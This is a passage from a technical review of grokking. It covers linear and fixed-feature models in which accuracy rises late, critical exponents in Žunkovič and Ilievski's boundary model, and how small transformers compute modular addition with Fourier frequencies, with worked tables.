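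They tried the measures on two problems. One was the linear student and teacher, with a tolerance of $10^{-10}$ and a range of $\rho$ values close to 1. The other was parity, in which a two-layer network had to predict whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. To lengthen the relative delay, they hid the relevant bits among extra random bits, a technique from *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023). On both problems, both measures of sharpness fell as the relative delay grew.

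In the linear model, absolute sharpness falls because the test loss reaches a given level later than the training loss, when only the slowest directions remain and the loss is falling slowly. Accuracy depends on the loss in the same way for training and test examples, so the slope of either accuracy curve at a given accuracy depends only on how fast the loss is falling at that point.

The paper gives the range of $\rho$ in the linear experiment as 1.003 to 1.1, which is odd because the test loss should level off at $1 - 1/\rho$ when $\rho$ is above 1. Even at $\rho = 1.003$, this is about 0.003, far above a tolerance of $10^{-10}$, so test accuracy should stay near zero. The paper may have inverted the ratio, or its approximate formula for the test loss may have omitted the constant.

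The trend doesn't depend on this. At a tolerance of 0.001 and a learning rate of 0.01, test accuracy takes about 270 steps to climb from 38% to 68% when $\rho$ is 0.5, and about 6,800 steps, roughly 25 times as many, when $\rho$ is 0.9. The same climb in training accuracy takes about 190 steps and 620 steps. Relative sharpness also falls as $\rho$ increases. Most of the change in test accuracy is hard to see on a logarithmic axis, because the climb covers a 1.5-fold range of steps when $\rho$ is 0.5 and a 1.9-fold range when it is 0.9.

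The explanation for the parity network is more speculative. Miller and colleagues suggest that with many irrelevant bits, the network finds the general solution only when the slow pressure towards simpler solutions has taken over from the faster pressure to fit the data. They point out that this can't explain the linear result, because their linear model has no pressure towards simpler solutions. The two problems may therefore show the same trend for different reasons.

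### Whether the rise marks a change in the student

Levi and colleagues conclude that grokking in their model is an artefact of how they define accuracy and doesn't reflect a change from memorisation to "understanding". The loss falls smoothly past the tolerance, and the choice of tolerance doesn't affect training. If $\rho$ is below 1, the student ends up with the teacher's rule, approaching it gradually from the first step.

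The objection is that the experimenter chooses the tolerance. When the test loss is $100\varepsilon$, accuracy is 8%, but making the tolerance 100 times as large raises the same student's accuracy at the same step to 68%. A classifier has no such setting. It picks the class with the largest logit, so multiplying all its logits by 100 doesn't change its answers. Its accuracy also isn't a function of its loss. Levi and colleagues acknowledge that the direct link between loss and accuracy is a peculiarity of their model.

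*Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* plots accuracy for a single run of a regression task at several tolerances. The run seems to grok at some tolerances but not at others, even though the training and test losses fall together throughout, with no delay between them. The paper concludes that loss is the better measure for regression.

The linear model is different because its test loss lags behind its training loss. *To Grok Grokking* also reports a delay in the loss, and one of its simulations shows the familiar plateau in test accuracy when scored with a tolerance. The tolerance therefore produces the plateau and the shape of the rise in accuracy, but not the lag in the loss.

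Linear regression can also generalise late without a tolerance. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* trained a linear model on squared error but counted a prediction as correct if it had the right sign. Accuracy on unseen examples was well below training accuracy from about epoch 20 to epoch 1,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data) and nearly matched it by about epoch 2,000. But this required weight decay and an unusual choice of starting weights, and some of the five runs never reached 100% accuracy.

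It is less clear how much of this applies to the networks in which grokking was discovered. In the published version of their paper, Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2024) say that their mechanism is "clearly not a general theory of grokking". It doesn't produce the rise in test loss seen in some runs, or the structured weights of networks that have learned modular addition. They compared it with a two-layer network trained on 50% to 90% of the addition table modulo 48. The delay grew roughly as $1/(\rho-c)^2$, similar to the linear formula, but they had to fit the constant $c$ to the data. In these runs $\rho$ was between about 0.05 and 0.08, where the linear theory predicts hardly any delay.

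In this model, a late, S-shaped rise in accuracy can come from a loss that falls smoothly, so the same rise in a real network can't by itself establish that the network has switched from memorising to applying a rule. A transformer that learns modular addition may still make such a switch. A closer comparison needs a model that gives definite answers. *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability* (Beck, Levi and Bar Sinai, 2024) replaces the tolerance with a decision boundary and again finds an accuracy formula based on the error function.

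## Classifiers with fixed features whose decision boundary moves past the test examples

A classifier needs no tolerance, because a test example becomes correct when its margin passes zero. The easiest classifiers to analyse have fixed features, meaning that training changes the weight on each feature of the input but not the features themselves. As the weights change, the decision boundary moves, and test examples become correct as it passes them. In the simplest cases, we can calculate when it passes each one.

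### Crossing times when every margin changes at the same rate

In linear regression, gradient descent shrinks the error exponentially, at a different rate in each direction. Amir begins with the simpler case in which a single rate $\kappa$ governs every test margin:

$$m_i(t) = m_{\infty,i} - d_i\,e^{-\kappa t}.$$

The margin starts at $m_{\infty,i} - d_i$ and climbs towards its final value $m_{\infty,i}$. Both constants are positive, so every example ends up correct. Setting the margin to zero gives the crossing time

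$$\tau_i = \frac{1}{\kappa}\ln\frac{d_i}{m_{\infty,i}}$$

for any example that starts out wrong. The accuracy curve is the cumulative distribution of these times.

The step at which an example becomes correct depends only on the ratio $d_i/m_{\infty,i}$. An example whose margin rises from −9 to +1 has a ratio of 10, so it becomes correct when the distance to its final margin has shrunk to a tenth of its initial value. An example whose margin rises from −0.9 to +0.1 becomes correct at the same step, even though the model is less confident about it both before and after.

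With $\kappa = 0.001$ per step, different spreads of the ratio produce all three shapes of accuracy curve.

| Ratios in the test set | Crossing times (steps) | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 12 | 2,303 to 2,485 | Jump |
| 2 to 50 | 693 to 3,912 | Ramp |
| Half from 2 to 2.2, half from 50 to 55 | 693 to 788, then 3,912 to 4,007 | Steps |

In the last row, accuracy stays at 50% for more than 3,100 steps. Every margin keeps rising during this plateau, and the training procedure doesn't change when the plateau ends. The ramp also need not be straight. If the ratios are spread evenly between 2 and 50, the first half of the examples take about 2,570 steps to cross the decision boundary, and the second half take only about 650.

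The rise lasts $\ln(r_{\max}/r_{\min})/\kappa$ steps, where $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest ratios. Multiplying every ratio by ten therefore delays the rise by 2,303 steps but doesn't change its length. Halving $\kappa$ doubles both the delay and the length of the rise.

The arithmetic is the same as in the two-circuit formula when the generalising weight $w_G$ stays at 1 and the memorising weight $w_M$ fades as $e^{-\kappa t}$. The thresholds $c_i/g_i$ then become Amir's ratios. Here the exponential comes from gradient descent rather than from an assumption about how circuits fade, but the ratios are still taken as given.

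Different rates can also produce a plateau. Amir shows that when a task has several independent components learned at different rates, their contributions to the test error can fall to a given tolerance at widely separated times. If the tolerance is 1% of each component's initial contribution, a component with a rate of 0.01 reaches it at step 230 and one with a rate of 0.001 at step 2,303. This result is about squared error. For accuracy to plateau, different test examples would also have to depend on different components. If half the examples depended on the fast component and half on the slow one, and all had ratios between 10 and 12, accuracy would stay at 50% from about step 250 to step 2,300.

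### A late rise that is almost instantaneous

Amir's main construction combines two rates in one score. The model has two training outputs and learns the first at a fast rate $\kappa_f$ and the second at a slow rate $\kappa_s$. The test inputs are numbers $z$ spread evenly over the intervals from −2 to −1 and from 1 to 2, and the correct class is the sign of $z$. The model predicts the sign of

$$F(t,z) = z\,(1 - 2e^{-\kappa_s t}) + \tfrac14\,e^{-\kappa_f t}.$$

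At the start, the score is $-z + \tfrac14$ and every answer is wrong. Much later it is close to $z$ and every answer is right. The first term changes sign at

$$t_\star = \frac{\ln 2}{\kappa_s}$$

for every $z$ at once, because each example has a ratio of exactly 2 in that term. On its own, it would produce the same instantaneous jump as the two-circuit simulation. The second term is what remains of the fast component. It nudges every score slightly towards the positive class, so positive examples become correct just before $t_\star$ and negative ones just after.

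The longer the model takes to reach $t_\star$, the less of the fast component is left to spread the crossing times out. Amir proves that all of them lie in an interval of length

$$\frac{1}{\kappa_s}\ln\frac{1+q}{1-q}, \qquad q = \tfrac14\,e^{-\kappa_f t_\star/2}.$$

The table uses units of time in which the fast rate is 1. The theorem's interval is loose, so the last column gives the length of the rise found by solving for the crossing times directly.

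| Slow rate | Time of the rise | Interval in the theorem | Actual length of the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 0.16 | 0.005 |
| 0.05 | 13.9 | 0.01 | 0.00001 |

Halving the slow rate doubles the delay but makes the rise 16 times shorter. As the slow rate approaches zero, the delay grows without limit and the length of the rise shrinks to zero.

Even this jump contains a short plateau. At $t_\star$ the first term is zero and the second is positive, so the model assigns every input to the positive class and accuracy is exactly 50%. Accuracy stays at 50% for about half the duration of the rise. No ordinary experiment would detect this plateau, because the whole rise could fit between two training steps.

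The squared error on the test set does not change abruptly when accuracy does. Amir calculates the squared risk, half the average of $(F - z)^2$, which starts at about 4.70 and has already fallen to 1.17 by $t_\star$. At a slow rate of 0.1, it falls by only about 3% over the interval in the theorem, while accuracy rises from 0% to 100%. Accuracy changes abruptly in this model because the examples share a threshold and their scores move smoothly past it.

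The early fit to the training data depends on how the two outputs are weighted. Suppose the fast output has a target of 1 and the slow one a target of 0.1. The training loss starts at 0.505 and falls to 0.01 by time 2.3, however low the slow rate is, because the slow output never accounts for more than 0.005 of the loss. But the test score multiplies this small output by $20z$, so it determines every test answer.

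Amir states that he chose this way of reading out the test answers to get the result. He proves that such learning problems exist, but does not claim that neural networks organise their outputs like this. The model also starts at 0% accuracy, which is unusual. With two classes, a network that has learned nothing about unseen examples would score about 50%, so 0% means that the model has every answer backwards.

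### A boundary that moves into the gap between two classes

In Žunkovič and Ilievski (2022), *Grokking phase transitions in learning local rules with gradient descent*, the spread of crossing times comes from the data rather than from a specially built score. In their first model, each input is a single number. Positive examples lie to the right of $\varepsilon$ and become exponentially rarer further out, negative examples mirror them on the left, and the gap between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ is empty. The model answers "positive" when the input is greater than $b$, its only parameter. Without regularisation, gradient descent moves this boundary according to

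$$b(t) = \bar x + \bigl(b(0) - \bar x\bigr)e^{-t},$$

where $\bar x$ is the average of the training inputs.

If the boundary starts inside the positive class, the model misclassifies every positive example between $\varepsilon$ and $b$. The margin of an example at $x$ is $x - b(t) = (x - \bar x) - (b(0) - \bar x)e^{-t}$. This is Amir's formula with the same $d$ for every example and a larger final margin for examples deeper inside the class. The model therefore classifies the deepest examples correctly first and those beside the gap last.

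Here is the rise for $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $\bar x = 0.05$ and a boundary that starts at 2.

| Time | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | 2.00 | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Test accuracy | 57% | 76% | 90% | 98% | 100% |

Training accuracy reaches 100% when the boundary passes the positive training example closest to the gap. If that example is at 0.3, this happens at time 2.05, and test accuracy reaches 100% at time 3.66. Žunkovič and Ilievski call the difference, here 1.6, the grokking time.

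By this definition, grokking can involve only a small rise in test accuracy. In the example, test accuracy is already 91% when the classifier has fitted the training data. With ten positive training examples, it would be about 95% on average, because one of the ten is likely to be close to the gap. The model describes the delay before the last few errors disappear, but not the long stretch at chance level in the original experiments.

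Some training sets never lead to perfect test accuracy. The boundary settles at $\bar x$, so it ends up in the gap only if $\bar x$ lies between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. Žunkovič and Ilievski call the chance of drawing a suitable training set the grokking probability. With two training examples per class, it is

$$1 - (1 + 2\varepsilon)\,e^{-4\varepsilon},$$

which is about 20% for $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 73% for $\varepsilon = 0.5$. In the other cases, the boundary stops inside one of the classes and accuracy stays below 100%, however long training continues.

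Regularisation acts like a wider gap, and how much wider depends on the type of penalty. A penalty of strength $\lambda_2$ on the square of the parameter, like weight decay, replaces $\varepsilon$ in the formula for the probability with $\varepsilon(1+\lambda_2)$. A penalty of strength $\lambda_1$ on the parameter's absolute value replaces it with $\varepsilon + \lambda_1$. For a narrow gap of $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a strength of 0.1 gives a probability of about 2% with the squared penalty and 21% with the absolute-value penalty.

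The grokking time also varies with the training set, and Žunkovič and Ilievski derive its full distribution. Larger training sets and wider gaps shorten the delay. The delay is longest when the boundary's final position is just inside the gap, because the boundary approaches that position exponentially, slowing as it nears the last examples. In the example above, raising $\bar x$ from 0.05 to 0.099 lengthens the delay from 1.6 to 5.3.

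### How examples near the edge shape the end of the rise

Žunkovič and Ilievski describe the end of the rise as a phase transition. The error on their infinite test set is positive up to a definite time $t_\varepsilon$ and exactly zero afterwards. In the journal version (Žunkovič and Ilievski, 2024), they compare the test error to a physical quantity such as magnetisation, and training time to inverse temperature. The rise can still be slow and continuous, because the term as they use it requires only a kink where accuracy reaches 100%. Other authors use the term for an abrupt change inside the network.

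Just before the kink, the error follows a power law,

$$\text{test error} \propto (t_\varepsilon - t)^\nu,$$

where $\nu$ is called the critical exponent. The table follows the error over a short final stretch of the rise and gives the share of it that remains.

| Exponent $\nu$ | With half the time left | With a tenth of the time left |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 57% | 16% |
| 1 | 50% | 10% |
| 2 | 25% | 1% |
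| 5 | 3% | 0.001% |

If the exponent is above 1, accuracy levels off as it approaches 100%, and if the exponent is below 1, accuracy climbs more and more steeply until it reaches 100%.

The one-dimensional model has an exponent of 1 because the density of examples beside the gap is finite and the boundary moves past them at a nearly constant speed at the end. In the second model, each class fills a ball in $D$ dimensions, and the boundary is a plane that turns about the origin. The model misclassifies the points in the slice that the plane still cuts from each ball. A thin slice of height $\delta$ has a width proportional to $\sqrt\delta$ in each of the other $D-1$ directions, so its volume is proportional to $\delta^{(D+1)/2}$. The exponent is therefore 2 in three dimensions and 5 in nine. In higher dimensions, a thin slice contains a smaller share of the examples, so accuracy approaches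 100% more gradually.

Examples that crowd towards the surface of the ball have the opposite effect. If their density grows as $\delta^{-\xi}$ near the surface, the exponent falls to

$$\nu = \frac{D + 1 - 2\xi}{2}.$$

More examples then remain to be corrected at the very end, so the rise ends more abruptly. This formula doesn't describe the start or the timing of the rise. Two runs can have the same exponent even if one takes far longer, as long as their examples are arranged the same way near the edge.

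The ball model also has a fast and a slow phase. The weight along the line between the two classes settles quickly, while the weights in other directions fade slowly. Some runs start with such small weights in the other directions that they reach perfect test accuracy during the fast phase, and the rest reach it during the slow one. Grokking times across many runs therefore form two separate groups. Averaging the raw accuracy curves of these runs could create a plateau that no single run has. Žunkovič and Ilievski avoid this when measuring the exponent, because they align the runs at the moment each reaches zero test error.

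### A test on a cellular automaton

To test these predictions, Žunkovič and Ilievski trained models on rule 30, a cellular automaton. Each cell in a row is black or white, and its next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. The model has to predict the next colour of every cell. One part of the model converts a cell's surroundings into a list of features, and a linear classifier predicts the colour from those features. In the first experiments, they fixed the features and trained only the classifier, using rows of three cells. They counted the cells it predicted wrongly in rows of any length.

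When the features recorded only the colours of the two neighbours, the error ended in a jump of one quarter. Žunkovič and Ilievski attribute the size of the jump to the four possible colour combinations of those neighbours. However many cells the test rows contain, those with identical features and the same current colour must become correctly classified at the same time. The decision boundary can therefore pass a large group of test examples at once, without any change in the features or the training.

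They then generated features at random and kept sets that allowed a perfect solution. These features also carried some information about more distant cells, so the examples were more spread out and the error fell continuously. For three such sets, the table compares the measured exponent with the exponent the ball formula gives for the measured dimension and crowding.

| Feature set | Effective dimension | Measured crowding $\xi$ | Exponent from the formula | Measured exponent |
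|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 3.8 | 1.8 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 0.40 | 0.84 |

Without crowding, the formula would give exponents of 2.0 to 2.4, so the crowding of examples near the edge seems to explain why the rise ends so abruptly. But the predictions match the measurements only loosely. The third is less than half the measured value, and all three crowding values are above 1, outside the range for which Žunkovič and Ilievski derived the formula. They describe the match as reasonably close in two of the three cases.

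Most of the distributions of grokking times had two peaks, as the ball model predicts. However, stronger weight decay often lengthened the grokking time, while in the ball model it shortens the delay. Žunkovič and Ilievski attribute this to correlations between the features, which the ball model does not include.

When the features were trained too, the exponent depended on the regularisation as well as the data. It was about 2.5 without regularisation, 0.9 with a penalty on squared parameters and 0.7 with a penalty on their absolute values. With fixed features, the same penalties had hardly changed it. The test error also fluctuated after reaching zero, especially with strong regularisation, so some test examples must have been misclassified again. The journal version calls feature learning a crucial aspect of grokking that the solvable models don't include.

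### When a longer delay makes the rise softer

A longer delay went with a softer rise in the tolerance-based linear model, but it goes with a sharper rise in Amir's construction. This is mainly because the ratios vary differently between examples, and less because Amir's model is a true classifier that doesn't need a tolerance. In linear regression, different test inputs need the loss to fall to different levels, so slower training spreads their crossing times further apart. In Amir's slow term, every example has a ratio of exactly 2, so there is no such variation for slower training to amplify.

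A small change to his construction reverses the result. If the ratios in the slow term range from 2 to 2.2, the rise lasts about $\ln(1.1)/\kappa_s$, which is 0.95 at a slow rate of 0.1 and 1.9 at 0.05. Doubling the delay now doubles the length of the rise, as in the linear model. The rise becomes sharper as it gets later only if the ratios get closer together as the slow rate falls.

The one-dimensional model of Žunkovič and Ilievski, which also has no tolerance, supports this reading. The later a run reaches full accuracy, the more slowly its accuracy rises at the end. Just before the last error disappears, accuracy rises at a rate of $(\varepsilon - \bar x)/2$. Moving $\bar x$ from 0.05 to 0.099, which lengthened the delay to 5.3, reduces this final rate by a factor of 50.

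In the classifier that Beck and colleagues study, one feature separates the two classes and $d$ others are noise. Write $b$ for the weight on the useful feature, $S$ for the weights on the noise and $\sigma$ for the strength of the noise. In the limiting case they analyse, accuracy is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{|b|}{\sigma\lVert S\rVert}\right),$$

where $\Phi(k)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable is below $k$. Accuracy is 50% when the fraction is 0, 84% when it is 1 and 98% when it is 2. Late in training, $|b|$ grows only as the logarithm of time while $\lVert S\rVert$ levels off, so each further increase of 1 in the fraction multiplies the training time by the same factor.

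That factor depends on $\rho = d/n$, the number of noise features per training example. At $\rho = 1/2$, a model first becomes able to separate the training examples using noise alone. As $\rho$ approaches 1/2 from below, the noise weights settle at larger and larger values and, if the noise is strong, the delay grows without limit. Beck and colleagues also solve a simplified version with two training points. With the value it gives for the noise weights, reaching 98% test accuracy takes about 4 times as long as reaching 84% at $\rho = 0.4$, and about 46 times as long at $\rho = 0.49$.

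A related model in Gning and Dohmatob (2026), *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, separates two causes of delay. Again, one core feature determines the class and the others are normally distributed noise. The input features are fixed, but the weight on the core feature is a product of two parameters, so it starts slowly and speeds up as it grows. The noise weights soon fit much of the training data and then shrink as the core weight $\theta$ rises from $\theta_0$ towards 1. Without weight decay, their approximations for large training sets with $\rho$ below 1 imply that

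$$\text{accuracy}(t) \approx \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}\;\frac{\theta_0}{1-\theta_0}\;e^{t/\ell}\right), \qquad \ell = \frac{1}{2(1-\rho)\,s},$$

where $s$ is the strength of the core feature. The table applies this at $\rho = 0.9$, starting from a baseline and then changing one setting at a time.

| Core strength $s$ | Initial core weight $\theta_0$ | Time at 60% | Time at 95% | Length of this climb |
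|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 2,160 | 3,100 | 940 |
| 0.005 | 0.01 | 4,320 | 6,190 | 1,870 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 4,470 | 5,400 | 940 |

A weaker core feature slows learning, so test accuracy starts rising later and takes longer to rise. A smaller initial weight delays the start by about as much but doesn't change how long the rise takes. The rise in the last row looks sharper than the one in the first row on a logarithmic time axis, although accuracy increases at the same speed in both.

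*Measuring Sharpness in Grokking* compares the test curve with the training curve to control for the overall speed of learning. This comparison would still distinguish two causes of delay in Gning and Dohmatob's model, a weak core feature and a small initial weight on that feature. When the core feature is weak, the noise weights fit most of the training data at a speed that hardly depends on it. Halving the feature's strength therefore makes the test curve rise later and more gradually, even relative to the training curve. Reducing its initial weight also delays the rise but leaves the relative sharpness almost the same.

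## Modular addition in a small transformer: what grows, what fades and which sums come right first

When a classifier has fixed features, training can only change the weight on each feature. A transformer that learns modular addition also has to build its features. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with weight decay on 30% of the 12,769 sums modulo 113, then reverse-engineered the algorithm from its weights. They trained it for 40,000 epochs, each of which was a single step on the whole training set. Test accuracy rose to nearly 100% after about 10,000 epochs.

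### Addition as rotation

The network turns numbers into angles. At frequency $k$, the number $a$ becomes the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. Adding two numbers then means adding two angles, and the sum wraps round after 113 because the angle has completed a whole number of turns. The calculation has three steps:

1. The embedding, a learned table with an entry for each input symbol, supplies $\cos(w_k a)$, $\sin(w_k a)$, $\cos(w_k b)$ and $\sin(w_k b)$.
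2. The attention layer and the neurons after it multiply these together and combine the products. For example, subtracting the product of the two sines from the product of the two cosines gives $\cos(w_k(a+b))$.
3. For each candidate answer $c$, the output layer computes $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ and adds up the results for several frequencies.

The logit of answer $c$ is therefore

$$z_c = \sum_k A_k \cos\bigl(w_k(a+b-c)\bigr),$$

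where $A_k$ is the height of the wave at frequency $k$. For 100 + 50, the right answer is 37, and $a+b-c$ is 113. That is a whole number of turns at every frequency, so every cosine equals 1, its maximum.

Waves at five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) account for 95% of the variance in the main network's logits. When Nanda and colleagues deleted everything except these waves from the finished network's logits, its loss fell by 70%. Deleting any one of the five raised the loss considerably. Four more networks, trained from different random starting points, used the same algorithm with three or four frequencies each.

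### Why the network needs several frequencies

A single wave gives the right answer the highest logit. The nearest wrong answer is 1/113 of a turn away, so for a wave of height 1 the right answer leads by only $1 - \cos(2\pi/113)$, or about 0.0015. Changing the frequency doesn't increase this lead because 113 is prime, so a different frequency only reorders the same 113 answers around the circle.

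A second frequency helps because different wrong answers score close to the right one at each frequency. With frequencies 1 and 10, the right answer's smallest lead over a wrong one is about 0.15, a hundred times as large as with one frequency. In the trained network, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14, almost as much as the right answer, but −0.990 at frequency 35. The table shows the effect of adding the network's five frequencies one at a time, with each wave at height 1.

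| Frequencies | Lead of the right answer over its nearest rival |
|---|---|
| 14 | 0.0015 |
| 14, 35 | 0.045 |
| 14, 35, 52 | 0.53 |
| 14, 35, 41, 52 | 1.10 |
| 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 | 2.41 |

A single wave of height 5 would give a lead of only 0.008. Combining waves lowers the loss without larger weights, as Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023) explain in *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, so weight decay favours several frequencies.

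Test accuracy can therefore stay near zero even after a network has learned one frequency well. The correct answer leads its neighbours on the circle by only 0.0015, so almost any disturbance puts a neighbouring answer ahead, and a near miss counts as an error.

### Three phases of training

To follow the algorithm during training, Nanda and colleagues defined two progress measures. Restricted loss is the loss when the logits keep only a constant and the waves at the five key frequencies, so it measures how well the network would do with the generalising circuit alone. Excluded loss is the loss on the training sums after deleting only the key frequencies from the logits. Deleting these few frequencies should hardly matter if the network has only memorised its answers, but should raise the loss if it calculates them with the waves.

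The measures divide the main run into three phases.

| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls | Stays high | Stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Rises | Starts to fall | Flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

During circuit formation, the network gradually switches from memorised to calculated answers on the training sums, while its training loss stays flat. The sum of its squared weights falls smoothly in this phase and more sharply during cleanup. Nanda and colleagues take this as evidence that weight decay drives both phases, and their networks didn't grok without some form of regularisation. All five networks finished memorising by about epoch 1,400, but they reached the later phases at different times.

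Test accuracy stays flat during circuit formation because the waves must first outweigh the memorising circuit's wrong answers. In an invented example, the memorising circuit favours the right answer's nearest rival on a test sum. If all five waves have height $A$, they give the right answer a lead of $2.41A$ over that rival, and the margin is this lead minus the lead the memorising circuit gives the rival.

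| Stage | Height $A$ | Lead from the waves | Lead from memorising | Margin | Margin from the waves alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early formation | 0.2 | 0.5 | 8.0 | −7.5 | +0.5 |
| Late formation | 2.0 | 4.8 | 6.0 | −1.2 | +4.8 |
| Cleanup | 2.5 | 6.0 | 3.0 | +3.0 | +6.0 |

The network gets this sum wrong until cleanup, although the waves alone would give the right answer from the first row. Nanda and colleagues found the same pattern in the real network. When they kept only the key frequencies in the logits, accuracy rose earlier than ordinary test accuracy did.

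This comparison is good evidence because it changes the network's output at each checkpoint and measures the effect. But it doesn't show that fading alone causes the rise in test accuracy, because restricted loss keeps falling during cleanup, so the waves are still getting stronger at the same time.

In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) trained ten one-block transformers on 20% of the sums modulo 113, then filtered the logits to keep only the eight frequencies that were strongest on the training data. The filtered logits reached 50% accuracy on unseen sums about 700 updates before the unfiltered ones, in runs that lasted 9,300 to 14,000 updates. Until then, even the filtered network got most unseen sums wrong, so most of the wait in these runs was for the waves to grow, and cleanup accounted for only the last part. The proportions may differ in the original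 transformer, because these networks were trained with updates of fixed length rather than a standard optimiser.

A simpler task shows cleanup more directly. Pearce and colleagues trained a small network to detect whether the first three digits of a 30-digit string of ones and zeros contain an odd number of ones. The other 27 digits are irrelevant, but the network at first used them to memorise its 1,200 training strings. Most of the weights then moved smoothly from the memorising solution to the general one. Test loss dropped sharply only when weight decay removed the last weights on the irrelevant digits.

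A measure can change before test accuracy does without detecting the generalising circuit. Sivasankar (2026), in *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, trained 180 transformers on modular multiplication and similar tasks and tracked how many hidden units shared the same strongest frequency or its equivalent. This measure often rose before grokking, but so did training accuracy, since the networks memorised their training data first in all 179 runs that grokked. The time at which the units converged was also only weakly related to the time of grokking (rank correlation 0.18). The evidence for restricted and excluded loss is stronger because they are measured by removing parts of the calculation, although restricted loss requires knowing which frequencies the finished network will use.

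### A new readout that generalises before the network does

The features can be good enough to answer unseen sums before the network's own output layer uses them well. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan tested this on 20 networks, each with one hidden layer of 512 neurons. They trained the networks on a random 80% of the sums modulo 31, which left 193 sums for testing. At regular intervals, they fitted a new linear readout to the hidden neurons' activity, using only the training sums. They never put this readout into the network, so it did not affect training.

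In every run, the refitted readout first reached 90% accuracy on the test sums at update 6,500. The network's own output first passed 90% between updates 9,631 and 11,665, at least 3,100 updates later. Between updates 4,500 and 12,000, a period fixed before the runs began, every training sum stayed correct and the training loss varied by less than 8%. Meanwhile, the share of the hidden activity that depended only on $a+b$ rose from about 2% to 12%. Even an ideal network of a closely related type would reach only 40%.

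So in these networks, part of the delay in test accuracy arises between the features and the output. But this result depends on how the new readout is fitted. In the transformers trained on addition modulo 113, the same kind of readout reached 50% accuracy about 1,200 updates after the network. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan attribute this to the readout treating all 56 possible frequencies alike, although the transformer's features carried only 7 to 13 of them. A readout limited to the eight strongest frequencies was again ahead of the network, by about 700 updates.

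There is also a proof that a refitted readout can be accurate from the first update while the network recovers only at the end. The proof starts from specially constructed weights and doesn't show that ordinary training would reach them. An accurate early refit shows that the features already contain enough information for this fitting method to find the answers, but not that the network's output layer is moving towards the refitted readout.

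### Frequencies that form one after another

The waves don't all form at the same time. The clearest timings come from 575-lab's *Grokking on modular addition*, a pair of published training runs rather than a research paper. The modulo 113 run closely follows Nanda and colleagues' setup and has a checkpoint every 100 epochs. Training accuracy passed 99% at epoch 136, and test accuracy passed 90% at epoch 10,017.

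The finished network used frequencies 21, 26, 34 and 44. For each one, 575-lab measured how cleanly the embedding placed the numbers around a circle at that frequency. This measure starts at around 50%, and the table gives the first checkpoint where it passed 90%. The last column gives the right answer's lead, calculated by assuming that the clean frequencies have waves of height 1 and the others contribute nothing.

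| Frequency | Clean by epoch | Lead with the frequencies clean so far |
|---|---|---|
| 34 | 4,100 | 0.0015 |
| 21 | 8,400 | 0.08 |
| 44 | 9,600 | 0.59 |
| 26 | 10,300 | 1.33 |

Frequency 34 was clean almost 6,000 epochs before test accuracy passed 90%, but one frequency alone gives almost no lead. The lead becomes substantial only with the third frequency, shortly before epoch 10,017. This calculation is crude because a frequency can contribute before its circle is 90% clean. For example, frequency 26 already accounted for 8.5% of the embedding's variance when test accuracy rose.

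Frequencies that arrive one at a time could produce steps in accuracy, but only if test sums also differ in some other way, because each new frequency increases the right answer's lead equally on every sum. Suppose the memorising circuit always favours the nearest rival, by a margin spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the test sums. Accuracy would then be about 8% with two frequencies, 59% with three and 100% with four. If the margin were the same on every sum, accuracy would jump from 0% to 100% when one of the frequencies arrived.

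Pearce and colleagues saw something similar in the loss of a network that learned addition modulo 67 with 24 neurons and four frequencies. Test loss fell after a short plateau at about step 45,000, just as the neurons with frequency 7 were settling into their final pattern. This doesn't show that accuracy also paused, or that this frequency caused the drop in loss.

The timings in the table come from one informal run, and even an identical setup can give different results. An earlier network that 575-lab trained with the same settings, random seed and training sums had five frequencies instead of four and reached 99.84% test accuracy instead of 100%. 575-lab attributes the difference to tiny rounding variations on the graphics processor, which grew over 40,000 steps.

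### Why some sums could have larger margins than others

In the ideal version of the algorithm, the right answer has the same lead on every sum, but not every network adds this way. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) call the ideal algorithm the clock and describe a second one, the pizza. They studied two one-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 59. The first had ordinary attention and mostly behaved like a clock. In the second, they fixed the attention to always give both inputs equal weight. This made it hard for the network to do the multiplication that the clock requires, and it learned the pizza algorithm instead.

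The pizza algorithm also places the numbers around a circle, but then it takes the point halfway between the two inputs. The direction of this midpoint identifies the answer, and its distance from the centre determines how confident the network is. On an ordinary clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the exact centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8. The sums are 8 and 10, but the network can't tell the two pairs apart. Its logits are approximately

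$$z_c = \sum_k \left|\cos\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos\bigl(w_k(a+b-c)\bigr), \qquad w_k = \frac{2\pi k}{59}.$$

The first factor depends on the difference between the inputs. It is 1 when they are equal and close to 0 when they are on opposite sides of the circle.

The next table compares 10 + 10 and 23 + 56, which both equal 20 modulo 59. The three frequencies are the main ones that Zhong and colleagues found in their pizza network, and their heights are assumed to be equal.

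| | 10 + 10 | 23 + 56 |
|---|---|---|
| Factor at frequency 3 | 1 | 0.53 |
| Factor at frequency 17 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Factor at frequency 44 | 1 | 0.34 |
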